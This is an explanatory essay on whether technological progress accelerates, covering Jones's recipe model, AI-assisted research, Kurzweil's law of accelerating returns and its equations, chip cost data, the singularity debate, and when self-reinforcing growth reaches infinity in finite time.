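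Combining ingredients can supply these enormous numbers of attempts. If each of N ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes, twenty make about a million and thirty make about a billion. Jones explains the result using a version that replaces the bell curve with an exponential distribution. In this version, multiplying the number of recipes by a thousand always improves the best one by about the same amount. Improvements become rarer as the best recipe gets better, so the best recipe improves only in proportion to N, even though the number of recipes grows exponentially with N. If the number of ingredients researchers have worked through grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by 2% a year.

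A rising number of inventions is therefore compatible with steady progress. In Jones's model, each useful new idea is only a small improvement, so steady growth requires ever more of them. Jones finds that yearly numbers of patents and academic publications have risen sharply. But the model makes a weak assumption, that researchers can sort through all 2^N recipes without using extra resources. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that progress would slow down if examining each recipe took real resources, because the number of recipes to examine grows faster than any exponentially growing supply of resources.

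### When AI chooses the combinations

AI could help by predicting which combinations are worth testing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) built an early model of this in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, intended for uses including drug discovery and materials science. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that researchers in the model get worse at searching as the number of possible combinations grows, so progress slows but never stops. AI can speed it up for a while, but eventually there are too many combinations for any search to keep up. With 266 ideas, there are already about as many combinations as atoms in the observable universe, though neither scientists nor machines have to examine them all to find good ones.

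Faster search can also change what researchers look for. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), firms choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often but adds more knowledge when it works. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until a rival's innovation replaces its own. AI performs a share of the research tasks, which makes every combination easier, especially distant ones.

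More automation makes firms more ambitious at first. But AI also helps their rivals, so each innovator has less time to earn back its costs. Large innovations are especially risky because they open up more opportunities for the firms that will replace them. Past some level of automation, the risk of being replaced outweighs the benefit of easier research, and firms go back to combining more similar ideas.

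In the main simulation, the distance between combined ideas peaks when AI performs about 80% of research tasks. Knowledge growth keeps rising after that because innovations become more frequent, though smaller. With other settings, distance peaks at about 25%, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70% and then falls. Progress can slow even as the number of discoveries rises, since ten innovations a year that each add 1% to knowledge contribute more than twelve that each add 0.7%.

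This shows only that automating research could slow it down. The settings are illustrative, and the reversal disappears if large innovations open up no more opportunities for rivals than small ones do. Evidence from actual research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5%. They also cite work by Hill and Stein showing that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led researchers to pay more attention to proteins whose structure had been unknown.

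Automation can raise growth in this model, but for any given share of automated tasks, knowledge eventually grows at a constant average rate rather than accelerating indefinitely. One reason is the assumption that the price of AI rises as fast as wages, so AI never becomes cheaper relative to human researchers. The main results therefore leave out the case most favourable to acceleration, in which new knowledge keeps making research cheaper.

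## What is the law of accelerating returns, and how well does it hold?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers the case that Bazzichi and colleagues left out, in which each advance makes the next one easier. Kurzweil proposed the law in a 1999 book and explained it more fully in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He claims that technology grows double exponentially, meaning that its rate of growth also rises exponentially.

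### Feedback, money and new paradigms

The argument starts from a feedback loop in which people use existing technology to make better technology. Kurzweil thinks biological evolution works the same way and regards technology as its continuation. This loop alone would produce exponential growth.

A second feedback loop is economic. As computers become more cost-effective, people buy more of them and put more resources into improving them, which raises the growth rate.

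Kurzweil accepts that every method eventually reaches a limit. Engineers can't make a transistor smaller than an atom, for instance. He calls each method a paradigm, and argues that when one nears its limit, people switch to another and growth continues. Computing has had five so far: electromechanical machines like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits (chips).

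Moore's law describes only the fifth of Kurzweil's computing paradigms. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so Kurzweil reckons that computing power quadruples in those two years. He expected the shrinking to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

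Nanotubes have not replaced silicon, and the AI chips of 2025 were still integrated circuits, which have kept improving. According to *Chip performance per dollar*, a data series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times as much computing per dollar.

Whether a succession of paradigms produces exponential growth depends on when each successor arrives. Suppose that each paradigm makes computing 1,000 times cheaper before it runs out. If each lasts 20 years, computing per dollar doubles about every two years for as long as the succession continues. If the first lasts 20 years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 40 years. If each lasts longer than the one before, growth slows.

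Kurzweil's main evidence that successor technologies arrive on time is that four of them did. He also argues that technological evolution has almost unlimited resources, because tools keep improving and human ingenuity and changing markets keep opening new directions. That is a reason to expect some successor, but it gives little indication of when it will arrive.

### How much progress fits into a century?

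Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, and that the first hundred years' worth will take only 25 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the amount of progress after T years is:

(10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

By this formula, a century contains about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 years of progress take about 30 years. We get almost exactly Kurzweil's own figures if we count each decade at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the first half of the third another 40, which makes 100 in 25 years. The whole century contributes 20,460.

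This error matters less than the uncertainty about the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubled every 15 years instead of every 10, the century would bring only about 2,200 years of progress. Kurzweil supports the ten-year figure with comparisons that are hard to check, such as his claim that the first twenty years of the 20th century brought more advancement than all of the 19th. Computing is a better test because researchers can measure its progress.

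### The equations

Kurzweil put the argument into mathematical form in an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is knowledge about how to build computers:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each effect, and dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge grows. So computing power is proportional to knowledge, and new knowledge is proportional to computing power. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

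dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge now grows by a constant proportion of itself, so both W and V grow exponentially. Kurzweil considers the first equation conservative, since separate innovations often multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm that each double a computer's speed together make it four times as fast.

For double exponential growth, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that these also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge then depends on the total amount of computing, N × V:

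dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂N × W

The growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N, so it rises in proportion to spending. If W₀ is the knowledge at the start, the solution is:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

Suppose knowledge at first grows 20% a year and spending doubles every ten years. The growth rate doubles along with spending, to 40% after ten years and 80% after twenty, and the doubling time of knowledge falls from 3.5 years to 1.7 years and then to about ten months. If spending then levels off, the growth rate stays at 80%, which is ordinary exponential growth. The second exponential therefore comes entirely from the assumption about spending.

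In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil solved a similar model incorrectly. His final formula raises a constant to a multiple of t², which makes the growth rate rise by the same amount every year rather than exponentially. He corrected this in the 2005 version.

The appendix also derives double exponential growth without relying on spending. If the speed at which knowledge grows were proportional to W², or to any other fixed power of W above 1, growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil doubts that knowledge can become infinite when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he thinks the data look double exponential. He therefore uses a weaker feedback, taken from the economics of networks.

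Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard, proposed that a network with n users has a value proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because a doubling of the internet makes it more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. He estimates that the value to each user grows as log n, so that the total grows as n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives his equation 14:

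dW/dt = W + W ln W

Kurzweil gives the solution as exp(e^t), but that solves the equation without its first term, W. Substituting u = ln W into the full equation gives du/dt = 1 + u, so u = Ce^t − 1 and the exact solution is W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C depends on the starting level. The error matters little, since both curves are double exponential.

The choice of W log W over a power of W is more important, and data could hardly settle it. If equation 14 and dW/dt = W^1.1 both start at W = 1, equation 14 gives the higher growth rate at every level of W between there and about five quadrillion. Yet the power version reaches infinity at t = 10, while equation 14 never does. The argument from networks doesn't settle the choice either, because the value of a network to its users is at best an analogy for how fast knowledge grows.

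### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the 20th century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy after inflation. On his reading, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He fits the data with this curve:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

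| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000, on Kurzweil's curve | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 50 million billion | 11 months |

The curve is hard to reconcile with the model behind it. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending. The curve's growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so spending on computing should also have risen only 3.4-fold during the 20th century. But in 1900 there was little to buy except mechanical calculators and tabulating machines, and Kurzweil puts the resources for computation at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005. Extra money must have raised the growth rate far less than the model implies, perhaps because improvements became harder to find.

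Other researchers see less acceleration in the same history. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found one major break in the trend, around World War II. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing*, he estimated that computer power grew by an average of close to 50% a year between 1940 and 2002. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that Sandberg and Bostrom found a tenfold gain in computing per dollar every 5.6 years, or 51% a year.

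The latest figures are almost the same. Epoch AI found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The 37-fold gain over nine years from the P100 to the GB300 also works out to about 49% a year.

These estimates use different machines and measures, so their close agreement is partly luck. Growth may also have been faster for a while, for instance in the 1990s, when Kurzweil found yearly doublings. But if the long-run rate was about 50% in the decades after 1940 and again in the 2020s, then most of the acceleration in computing happened once, in the middle of the 20th century, and the history of computing looks more like a change of growth mode than double exponential growth.

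Kurzweil published a later version of his chart in 2012, with data up to 2010. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI research organisation, decided not to rely on it. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* explains that the researchers could not find his data sources and did not know whether he had adjusted for inflation.

### What $1,000 buys

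Kurzweil used the curve to forecast when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and in 2005 about 10^16. Both times he forecast about 2023. He expected one cent to buy the same amount by about 2037, and $1,000 to buy as much as all human brains combined have by about 2049.

At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. An operation on an 8-bit number, a common format in AI, counts as eight bit-operations, so $1,000 bought about 1.8 × 10^14 such calculations per second. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was 10^16, which is 57 times more. The best value in Epoch AI's data was Google's TPU v6e chip, which fell short by a factor of 22. Even that comparison favors Kurzweil's forecast, because Epoch AI prices the chip at roughly what Google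 pays to have it made.

The gap remains under other definitions. Adjusting for inflation narrows it by less than half, and including the rest of the server, which Epoch AI's prices leave out, would widen it. Even if we count every bit-operation as a full calculation, the average dollar bought only a seventh of the computation Kurzweil predicted.

At 49% growth a year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2036, some 13 years later than forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the same growth rate in November 2026. On Kurzweil's curve, computing per dollar should by now double every 11 months, but it doubles about every 20, so the forecasts for 2037 and 2049 will probably miss by much more. The test that matters for a double exponential is whether the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the forecast has so far failed it, although a factor of 57 is small on a chart that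 spans more than twenty powers of ten.

The recent figures also loosely test the idea that money raises the growth rate. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. In Kurzweil's second model, a 16-fold rise in resources makes the growth rate 16 times as high. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, so growth accelerated somewhat, but not on that scale. But three years is a short period, and AI chips are only part of all computing.

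In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes a more modest trend. His new chart of computing per dollar since 1939 shows what he calls a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. He also narrows the law. The 2001 essay applied it to all technology and to any true evolutionary process, while the book's introduction applies it to information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

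The book's figures are consistent with this change. Kurzweil calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which agrees with the doubling time he gives of about sixteen months. His old curve implied a gain of about 220,000-fold over the same years, twenty times as much, and in 2001 he had reported a shorter doubling time of one year. He has nevertheless kept the date of 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, a term he uses as a metaphor and not for a literal infinity.

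### Other technologies

Computing might be a special case. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, looked at six measures of progress: the storage, transmission and processing of information, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the series begin in the 19th century. They kept only the machines that set a record, to trace the limit of what was possible at each date.

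The doubling time shrank in all six series, so growth at a constant rate fitted none of them. This supports Kurzweil against anyone who extends Moore's law unchanged into the distant past. But Nagy and colleagues could not tell what kind of acceleration this was. A hyperbola, a double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a single break all fitted about equally well, although they imply very different futures. Compared with the hyperbola, the pair of exponentials did slightly better on five of the six measures, and the double exponential did slightly worse on four. These differences are too small to settle which curve is right, and a curve that fits the past well may still forecast badly.

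Outside information technology, progress is usually much slower. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies and found no statistically significant improvement in 13 of them, including petrol, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. The other 53 improved at very different rates.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time for the cost to halve |
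|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| PVC plastic | 7% | 10 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 4% | 17 years |
| US milk | 2% | 35 years |

Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the US has generally risen by a factor of two or three since the industry began. Kurzweil could reply that these are not information technologies. That reply fits the 2024 version of the law, but not the claim that the law holds for all technology. DNA sequencing is a better example for him. In 2024 he reported that the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen by about 99.997% since 2005.

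Farmer and Lafond also tested whether such trends can support forecasts. In their model, a technology's cost changes each year by its own average percentage plus a random shock with a permanent effect. For each technology, they chose various past dates, estimated the average rate from the five yearly changes before each date, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for one year's shock tending to carry over into the next, the errors in more than 6,000 forecasts were about as large as expected under the model.

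So for most technologies, the best simple forecast is that costs will keep falling at their usual rate, with more uncertainty the further ahead we look. This is evidence for exponential improvement, with no sign of a second exponential. The test could easily have missed one, though, because most of the records cover only 10 to 40 years. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

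The same kind of data could show whether the growth of an industry speeds up its progress, as Kurzweil's second loop requires. Under Wright's law, a rival to Moore's, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws and found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time. When one was badly wrong, the other usually was too. We should expect this if production grows exponentially, since costs then fall exponentially under both laws. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much faster a technology would improve if people made more of it.

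### The falling cost of AI

Calculations per dollar don't measure what people get from computers. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, they tracked the cheapest AI model that could reach it at each date. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

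On average, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the research, lists the comparable yearly factors for other technologies: 1.84 for DNA sequencing, 1.51 for computing, 1.16 for lithium-ion batteries and 1.05 for electricity in US homes. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973. This hardly matters for computing, because the growth rate for AI chips since 2023 is about the same.

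*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives an earlier, lower estimate of a 5- to 10-fold fall in price a year, and cites work on two mathematics tests in which the cost fell about 3-fold a year on one and 24-fold on the other. Good scores can overstate useful ability if developers train their models for the tests. But by any of these estimates, the price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of computing.

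Better chips can explain only a small part of this fall in cost. If hardware performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year and the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold, something else must contribute a factor of almost nine, presumably more efficient models and competition between AI companies. This resembles Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, since software has improved quickly on top of slower improvement in chips. His hardware forecasts were too optimistic, but the cost of these AI tasks is falling faster than he expected the cost of hardware to fall.

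Three years of data cannot show whether the fall in price is accelerating. For any one level of performance, the fall slows from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that level to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can at first charge extra for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The 13-fold average therefore depends partly on a steady supply of new abilities that start out expensive and quickly become cheap.

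## Is any moment on an accelerating curve special?

Kurzweil still dates the Singularity to 2045, but nothing unusual happens to any of his curves in that year. On an exponential curve, no date stands out at all, because moving along the curve has the same effect as changing its scale. Suppose that the level of a technology is 1 in 1900 and doubles every ten years:

level = 2^((year − 1900)/10)

Adding 30 to the year multiplies the level by 2³ = 8, whatever the starting year. The curve from 1930 onwards therefore has the same shape as the curve from 1900 onwards, but is eight times as tall. If the curve also extends back indefinitely, people in 1930 and people in 2000 could both truthfully say that the last ten years had brought as much progress as all of earlier history.

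### The moving knee

On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve seems to stay flat for a long time and then turn sharply upwards. This apparent turn is called the "knee". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defined it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and wrote that information technology was beginning to reach it.

But the position of the knee depends on where the chart ends. If we define it as the year in which the curve passes a tenth of the chart's height, it always comes 33 years before the right-hand edge:

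| Last year on the chart | Level in that year | Apparent knee |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 32 | 1917 |
| 2000 | 1,024 | 1967 |
| 2050 | 32,768 | 2017 |
| 2100 | 1,048,576 | 2067 |

On the chart that ends in 2100, the curve in 1967 is at about one ten-thousandth of the full height, too low to see. The physicist Theodore Modis adds in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the knee disappears on a logarithmic axis, where an exponential is a straight line. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson as saying that if the chart is redrawn five years later, the knee will have moved by five years.

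Kurzweil's statements fit this pattern. About two decades after he announced the knee, The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes him as writing that "we are finally getting to the steep part". If his figures for computing per dollar are plotted up to 2023 on a chart one metre high, every point up to 2005 lies within a tenth of a millimetre of the bottom.

An exponential has a characteristic timescale, its doubling time, but this is the same at every date, so it doesn't make any date special. Other accelerating curves can have a distinctive date. If a total is the sum of a slowly growing exponential and a fast-growing one that starts smaller, the fast one overtakes the slow one at a definite date.

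The argument also applies only partly to the double exponential growth that Kurzweil claimed in 2001. The growth rate on such a curve keeps rising, so someone who measured it could work out the date. But the curve has no break, and its growth rate follows an exponential, which has no knee.

### Always near

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if the singularity is the point where an exponential curve looks vertical, it will appear to be just ahead of everyone, wherever they are on the curve. He imagines Benjamin Franklin (who had died in 1790) drawing the chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to happen. He expects that charts drawn a thousand years from now will still show it as near.

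Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker. He uses a chart by Kurzweil on which the gaps between major events in evolution and technology shrink towards the present. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one shows years before the present. The writer Kevin Drum extended the line and found that the singularity should already be happening. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, objected that a line can't be extended this way on a logarithmic time axis. He was right, because each step to the right divides the remaining years by ten, so the axis never reaches the present.

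In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton CITP blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten argues instead that exponential growth is ordinary. Bank balances and economies grow exponentially too, but more slowly than computing. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and thinks almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

The case against a special point is sound for exponentials but doesn't cover every accelerating curve. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that the growth rate of the world's population rose over the long run from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Some models of such growth reach infinity at a fixed date.

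It also doesn't cover events unrelated to the speed of change. Water that cools at a steady rate freezes at 0°C, though you might not be able to predict this from a chart of its temperature up to that point. When a reader raised phase transitions in 2026, Kelly agreed that "we could have a phase transition any day now". He had argued in his essay that people notice such changes only in hindsight, as the first speakers of language presumably did. If so, the change would be real even though nobody could date it at the time.

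### Levels from outside the curve

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil conceded that from a mathematical perspective "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite. In his reply to Kelly, he accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that growth becomes explosive once it reaches levels that transform the world. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, and only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with far greater consequences.

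This is a good answer to Kelly, because an exponential curve has no natural unit of size, but the things it affects do. Here the level that mattered depended on the number of people in the world. There were about 6 billion by then, so 80 million nodes meant more than one for every hundred people. The earlier 80,000 nodes had meant fewer than one for every 50,000 people.

The capacity of the human brain is another such level. Kurzweil estimates that simulating a brain takes between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 worth of AI chips had passed the low end of that range by the end of 2025 and should reach the high end about a decade later.

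Uncertainty about a level makes the date of crossing it uncertain. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case computers could fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power grows by 50% a year, the difference between these estimates amounts to about 40 years.

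A fixed length of time, unlike a fixed amount, covers the same percentage change anywhere on an exponential curve. People with fixed timetables therefore fall further behind in absolute amounts, but they don't have to cope with a larger percentage change. For example, if a legislature needs two years to pass a law and computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, computing per dollar improves 2.2-fold while the bill is pending, in any decade. Similarly, if a technology doubles every ten years, a 40-year working life always spans a 16-fold improvement.

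That percentage rises only if the growth rate rises. On the curve that Kurzweil fitted to computing in 2001, computing improves 1.4-fold during a two-year legislative process that starts in 1900, almost 5-fold during one that starts in 2025, and 52-fold during one that starts in 2100. The doubling time eventually falls below any given length, though the curve never breaks. But the long-run growth of computing has hardly sped up since the 1940s, so legislatures have probably not faced this kind of acceleration from it.

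Kurzweil's "rupture" is relative to an observer in the same way. He wrote in 2005 that growth will appear to rupture history from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". He also imagines scientists who think a thousand times faster than people do now. If technology doubled every month, an ordinary person would see it improve 4,096-fold in a year. To one of these scientists, each doubling would seem to take 83 years, which is slow by present standards.

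### A wall or a horizon?

Vinge's limit of prediction depends on the arrival of minds smarter than human ones, not on the shape of a growth curve. In 1993, he expected technology to create such minds and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that people would have to discard their old models of the world once it did. Science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

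Vinge's main analogy is with the rise of humans. Animals often adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Smarter minds would make a similar break with the human past. Greater speed alone might not be enough. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. If a fast human mind only reached the same results sooner, forecasters could bring their dates forward, but a better kind of mind might produce things no forecaster had thought of.

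For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) collected comments on the idea from thirteen people. They most often criticized the claim that smarter minds would be unknowable. In Vinge's summary, Hanson objected that any mind with human-level understanding could grasp a smarter one at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge still leaned towards the claim but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He was more confident of the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

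The debate continued on an email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), where Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people in a limited way. Butterflies avoid large animals, and fleas live off humans without understanding them, so people might predict some of the behaviour of much smarter minds. But the predictions that fail could be the ones that matter most, just as a flea's instincts help it find a host but don't warn it about flea powder.

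Michael Lorrey argued in the same exchange that the singularity is a horizon that people never reach, because they can see further ahead as they become more intelligent. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it "more properly as a horizon". He kept the word "singularity" partly because the change might be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and partly because someone who went through it might not remain the same person in any meaningful sense. It would be odd, for example, to describe an embryo becoming a child as an embryo widening its horizon.

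The limit on how far ahead people can forecast could be a horizon that moves forward with time or a wall at a fixed date. Suppose forecasters can normally see 20 years ahead. With a horizon, they can see to 2020 from 2000 and to 2040 from 2020. With a wall in 2030, they can see only ten years ahead from 2020, and the distance shrinks every year. The arrival of smarter minds could be a wall for people who stay as they are, while people who become smarter along with the technology would experience a horizon.

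Even if there is a point beyond which some things can't be predicted, others may still be predictable. Tim Tyler notes in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that some things are unpredictable over a few seconds, while others are highly predictable over billions of years. Smarter minds could make the technology of 2050 impossible to foresee without affecting forecasts of eclipses, unless they changed the Moon's orbit.

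Kurzweil compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which he considers difficult but not impossible to see past. People can infer what the inside of a black hole is like, and he thinks they can also reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity. He found this hard in the 1980s but changed his mind after about twenty years of thinking about it, so his own horizon moved without any enhancement of his brain. The comparison makes such forecasts seem better supported than they are, because physicists reason about black holes with a theory of gravity that has passed many tests elsewhere, and nobody has a similarly tested theory of minds much smarter than ours.

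### Acting on a smooth curve

Smooth growth can still create a deadline for acting. A comment on *singularity is near* retells a children's puzzle about a pond in which water lilies double every day and will cover the whole surface on day 30. Someone who waits until the lilies cover half the pond has one day left. If cutting them back takes three days, the work has to start by day 27, when they cover an eighth of the pond. If it takes a week, the work has to start by day 23, when they cover less than 1%.

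Nothing happens to the lilies on day 23 or day 27. The deadline depends on the size of the pond, the doubling time and the speed of the gardener. More generally, if a quantity doubles every T years and people need d years to act, they have to start when it reaches this fraction of the limit they want to enforce:

1 / 2^(d/T)

If a law takes two years and the technology doubles every 20 months, this is 44% of the limit. If the technology doubles every six months, it is about 6%.

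People still have to choose the limit. Modis suggests that growth has no serious effect on society until it reaches about 10% of its eventual ceiling. By the early 1930s, for instance, cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport, and cumulative US oil production had reached about 7% of the ceiling on his fitted curve. But a ceiling is hard to know in advance, so this rule is more useful for studying past growth than for making laws.

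Any practical limit is therefore partly a convention, like a speed limit of 50 km/h. Cars don't start to behave differently at 51, but drivers and police need a number. Waiting for the knee, the point where the curve seems to turn sharply upward, would work poorly because on a chart that ends today the knee always seems to be in the recent past.

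## When does self-reinforcing growth run to infinity by a fixed date?

An exponential curve has no special date, but some faster curves do, because they reach infinity at a finite time. The difference lies in how strongly the level of technology affects the speed of its improvement. The usual model is:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its yearly gain, and k is a constant. The power r measures the strength of the feedback, since doubling A multiplies the yearly gain by 2^r. At r = 0 the gain is constant and A rises in a straight line. When r is between 0 and 1, the gain rises but the growth rate, which is the gain divided by A, falls. At r = 1 the gain is proportional to A, so growth is exponential. Above 1 the growth rate rises with A, and growth is hyperbolic.

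The table compares six values of r for a technology that starts at level 1 and at first grows by 2% a year.

| r | Effect of doubling A on the yearly gain | Level after 49 years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.98 | never |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 2.22 | never |
| 1 | × 2 | 2.66 | never |
| 1.1 | × 2.14 | 2.81 | year 500 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | 3.84 | year 100 |
| 2 | × 4 | 50 | year 50 |

For any r above 1, growth reaches infinity after 1/((r − 1)g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. With r = 1.001 and a starting rate of 2% a year, that would take 50,000 years. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) notes that the date gets later as r approaches 1 but remains finite until r is exactly 1. He had been surprised that a power of 2 was enough to produce infinity.

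Several weak effects can combine to give a power above 1, even if new ideas get harder to find. Sandberg describes a model in which research depends on existing knowledge and on capital such as machines. If each enters with a power of 0.6, growth runs to infinity by a fixed date, although neither alone would sustain even exponential growth. This happens because the two powers add up to more than 1 and knowledge helps to produce more capital.

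In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) derives a similar condition for AI that does AI research. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, with λ at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Suppose also that each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 2^β, because researchers find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1. But if A is the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A also doubles the number of researchers. Then r is 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β.

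Some economists reject any power r other than 1 on principle. They argue that r above 1 gives infinite knowledge at a future date, while r below 1 implies that knowledge was zero at some past date. Sandberg replies that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. A hyperbola could accurately describe growth through a thousandfold improvement and fail after that.

### A test for any feedback

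The strength of the feedback may not follow a power of A at all. In the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), the speed of improvement can depend on the level in any way. At level A, the next small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level A₀ gives the time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A reaches infinity at t* if the integral is finite, and never does if it is infinite. f must also stay above zero, or growth stops before A reaches infinity. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) names this criterion after its author, Osgood.

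For well-behaved functions, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if f(A) outgrows every fixed multiple of A. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) explains that it is enough for f(A) to grow at least as fast as A raised to some power greater than 1. A log A falls in the narrow gap between these two conditions. The next table compares it with an exponential and with the square law. All three start at level 1 and grow by 2% a year at first. The middle curve uses A(1 + ln A), the feedback in Kurzweil's equation 14, because A ln A is zero at level 1.

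| Year | A | A(1 + ln A) | A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 5.58 | infinity |
| 100 | 7.39 | 595 | – |

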